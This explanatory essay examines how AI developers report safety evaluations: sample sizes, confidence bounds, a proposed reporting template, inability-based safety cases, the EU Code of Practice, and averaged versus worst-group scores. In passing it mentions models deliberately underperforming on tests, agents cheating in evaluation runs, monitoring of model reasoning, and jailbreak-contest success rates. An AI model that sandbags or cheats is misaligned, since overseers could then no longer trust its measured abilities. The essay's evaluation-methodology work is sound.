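Some cards give more than an average. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading a model's reasoning. The section gives aggregate findings in less than a page, followed by about six pages on individual test environments. In the card's change log, OpenAI (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

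Sample sizes can be very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If results from the same academic are similar, the test may provide little more information than seven independent items would. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory and published both numbers, so readers can see this problem.

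### Numbers that readers need to weigh a clean result

Kaur looked for such numbers in nine public disclosures about frontier models. Only one result included exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. It was presumably the Claude 2 result of four flagged prompts out of 328, since the Claude 2 card was among the nine. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results within a test were correlated. Kaur describes the review as preliminary and plans to publish a full version separately.

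Unless a report gives both the number of prompts tested and the number of harmful outputs, readers can't calculate even the simplest confidence bound on the failure rate. "No harmful outputs observed" could describe a test of 30 prompts or 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 9.5% for 30 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once for each category of harm and each model. The table shows some of the main fields with imaginary entries for a test on which a model had no failures.

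| Field | Imaginary entry | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category and threat | Writing fraudulent emails for a novice | Which claim the test concerns |
| Unit of one trial | One prompt | Whether the developer counted related attempts separately |
| Trials and failures | 400 and 0 | An upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate |
| Replies per prompt | 1 | Whether the rate is per prompt or per reply |
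| Correlation between related prompts | 0.1, in groups of 10 | An effective sample of about 211 prompts |
| Detection rate on a positive control | 80% | How often the procedure catches an unsafe model |
| Claim supported | The odds of a 1% failure rate at least halve | Whether the conclusion goes beyond the data |

If the worrying failure rate is 1%, the developer needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Because its 400 prompts are correlated, their effective sample size is only 211, so the developer can make only the weaker claim in the last row.

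The template also has fields for how much the test prompts differ from each kind of real use, whether results hold when the prompts are reworded, and how the model does against new kinds of attack. If a developer suspects that a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so on the form and name the other evidence it is relying on. Most fields take little extra work because the developer already has the figures. The main exception is the false-positive rate of a red-teaming procedure.

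The form would be more useful if developers also had to report the language, kind of user or context with the worst results within each category of harm, such as cyberattacks or self-harm. Without this requirement, System B's form would look good in every category as long as its neglected language made up a small share of each test.

### Reasons for thinking that a score means safety

A company can report complete numbers without explaining why a given score implies safety. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually left out that explanation, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

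OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its o3 model. It said that the first test was close to saturation and that o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but the company did not state what percentage would have counted as dangerous.

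Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". That sentence would also be true of a model that reliably helped with only one bottleneck, or of one that helped with all of them a third of the time. To support its claim, DeepMind published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

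Stein-Perlman also found that companies changed how they interpreted a test without saying so. Writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported only that they scored below that benchmark's threshold.

The other half of the criticism concerns elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already measured 0.51 for the older model. The difference between evaluators was about ten times the difference between models, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on its only AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several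 attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison, so they show that large shortfalls happen but not how common they are.

One reader replied that very high thresholds may be justified. The tests of the time required neither long-term memory nor continuous learning, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use in a real project. This is a reasonable defence of releasing a model with high scores, but a developer relying on it would need to say so. It also means that the scores are no longer the evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a test that is easier than the real task can rule out a capability only when a model fails it.

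#### Changes since 2025

Companies' practice has moved toward Stein-Perlman's criticism, though none of their 2026 documents is framed as a reply to it. OpenAI now separates the tests it bases a rating on from the ones it ran for information. Google includes sections on elicitation, on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them, and on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Outside organisations also test some models before release and publish what they find.

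SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the value of such testing. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards. Results on biology benchmarks were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no sudden jump. But on one benchmark, about evading biosecurity screening, an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests, although a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after getting access. By November 6, OpenAI had supplied updated versions, and the one without the filters refused every request on that benchmark.

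Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so this gap probably never put ordinary users at risk. But a test of the finished product would have shown a perfect refusal rate, and an average over many kinds of biological request could have hidden a failure in one of them. Stein-Perlman doubted that companies' own test results would change their decisions much, but in this case an outsider's result led to a change in the model in about a week.

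### The premises of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. One that argues from inability needs at least four premises:

1. Evaluators have identified every route by which the system could cause severe harm.
2. Each route requires success at something the tests measure, so a system that fails the tests can't complete the route.
3. Evaluators brought out the system's abilities at least as well as anyone will after release.
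4. With that elicitation, the system's success rate was too low to matter.

The first three correspond to assumptions that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls comprehensive threat modeling, proxy task validity and adequate elicitation. Only the fourth involves test scores, and an average is often the wrong score to use for it.

Suppose one route to an attack has three necessary steps, on which a model succeeds 90%, 90% and 0% of the time. A second route has three steps at 10% each. The first route has the higher average, 60%, but it can't be completed unless a person can do the last step. The second averages only 10%, but an attacker who can try each step 50 times and recognise success will complete it about 98% of the time. Each route should therefore be judged by the model's score on its hardest step, and the model as a whole by the route where that score is highest.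 The average across all six steps is 35%, which doesn't show which route is feasible.

Results by subgroup would show which steps belong to which route and which steps particular attackers could do themselves. Results from repeated attempts would show how reliable a score of zero is. If the system failed the seemingly impossible step in all of only ten attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, and at that rate an attacker who can retry could also use the first route.

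#### Assumptions that a score can't support

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three premises for misuse by people, at least in principle. Evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding threats and drawing out the model's abilities. They can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, which SecureBio received. They lose this advantage if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them.

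For a system that might cause harm on its own initiative, they currently see no way to justify a claim that evaluators have brought out all of its abilities. The system could find ways to cause harm that no person has thought of, use abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, or underperform on tests on purpose.

Claims about models that don't exist yet need more. Developers often plan to watch for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this plan. Evaluators must:

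- foresee the threats that future models will pose
- have tasks that measure the precursors
- be right that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability
- bring the precursors out fully
- have enough of a gap between precursor and danger to react
- track everything that makes models more capable
- forecast accurately from all of this

The Zero Energy results showed on a small scale how a correct pass for one model can give no warning about the next.

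Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They also propose that a developer of a high-risk system stop development if it cannot justify its assumptions. This second rule is demanding, because Barnett and Thiergart say developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions. A regulator could require developers to publish their assumptions without adopting the rule on stopping development.

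In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart support their view that tests give only lower bounds on a model's abilities with results from one benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw at first, but with better tools built around it, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts. Stein-Perlman cites the same episode and adds that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so the developer's conclusion was right although its reasoning was wrong.

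Their claim that tests can't provide upper bounds is correct if the bound must hold for every possible elicitation method. It doesn't contradict the zero-failure bound, which limits how often a system succeeds when evaluators run it in a stated way on a stated set of tasks. An inability argument needs an upper bound under the best elicitation a realistic attacker could manage, so premise 3 has to cover the difference between that elicitation and the evaluators'. The example dates from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart tentatively suggest that future models may depend less on special tools, which would make shortfalls of that size rarer.

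### How far developers still rely on inability

By 2026, developers of the leading models no longer relied only on the models' inability to cause harm when arguing that they were safe. An August 2025 post linked from Stein-Perlman's is titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, then describes the protections the company strengthened in response. EconoTimes reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

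Anthropic offers the same model under two names, depending on its safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer the model to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or cybersecurity work have to apply. The safeguards and application process would be unnecessary if the underlying model were unable to do harm.

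Developers still make inability arguments, but now often about higher thresholds. Once a model crosses one threshold, the developer relies on safeguards at that level and argues that the model hasn't reached the next, as Anthropic does with CB-2. Developers also still make inability arguments about AI research, where Google reports no significant overall acceleration and OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Sol below High. These remaining claims need stronger evidence than earlier ones because they concern more extreme harms. The models are also much closer to having the capabilities in question.

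The shift also changes which averages matter. A case based on safeguards depends on refusal rates and on how often filters catch harmful requests. The main danger with these measures is a small group of unprotected prompts. Google's report therefore has one section on the coverage of its safeguards and another on their resistance to attack.

### The EU code and American rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and comes closer than most rules to requiring companies to give the missing reasons.

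Signatories commit to eliciting at least as much capability from a model as realistic misusers could, and to testing it with tools like the ones it will have in use. Evaluations must be rigorous enough that their results are internally and externally valid, and reproducible. Each signatory must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would make its explanation no longer hold. This last requirement resembles the list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart proposed.

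The code requires at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It sets no minimum number of test items and does not require a worst-group score. Five examples are enough to reveal a badly designed task or a judge's misreading of the replies, but they are unlikely to include rare failures. If a system fails 1% of the time, five replies have about a 5% chance of including a failure. The public may see only a summary of the report.

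American rules are looser. Guidance from NIST, the national standards agency, is voluntary. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators, but it lets the developers choose the assessment methods.

### For and against a single score

The best argument for single scores is that people can use them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives one score per model for each of its benchmarks. It covers up to 54 models on the same private test items, which no developer's own card does. The table shows three models from November 2026. Lower scores are better in every column.

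| Model | Attacks on chemical safeguards that succeed | Attacks on biological safeguards that succeed | Runs in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models come in the same order in every column, so an average over the columns would rank them correctly. A single figure also suits a threshold fixed in advance. If a regulator announces that a model scoring above 2% needs stronger safeguards, the developer can't later point to a different number. The cards that Stein-Perlman criticised reported plenty of results but didn't state which results would change the conclusion. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* mostly criticises pass/fail labels, but accepts them where the thing measured is stable and suitable for one scale and where someone has justified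 the decision rule.

Those conditions are hard to check from the score alone, because the cheating figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheats 20% of the time.

Averages over attempts can hide differences between people in the same way. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of results, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. Those participants averaged about 133 successes each, and some of them must have had success rates far above 2.8%.

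*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* reports a similar problem with an AI judge in a pilot study of 54 outputs. The judge agreed with the author's labels between 67% and 98% of the time, depending on the kind of label, but it agreed on none of the outputs that the author had labelled as risky. The sample is too small to estimate how often judges fail, but it shows that a high average can hide this kind of failure.

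Reporting results for each group of prompts reveals bad results that an average hides, but it also makes selective quotation easier. From a table with 20 rows, a developer can quote the best result and a critic can quote the worst. A developer can also merge a bad group with a good one after seeing the results. Fixing the groups and the threshold before the test prevents most of this. The developer can then publish the average for comparison between models and apply the threshold to the worst group that has enough prompts to measure. It can also publish the raw counts for every group alongside that result.
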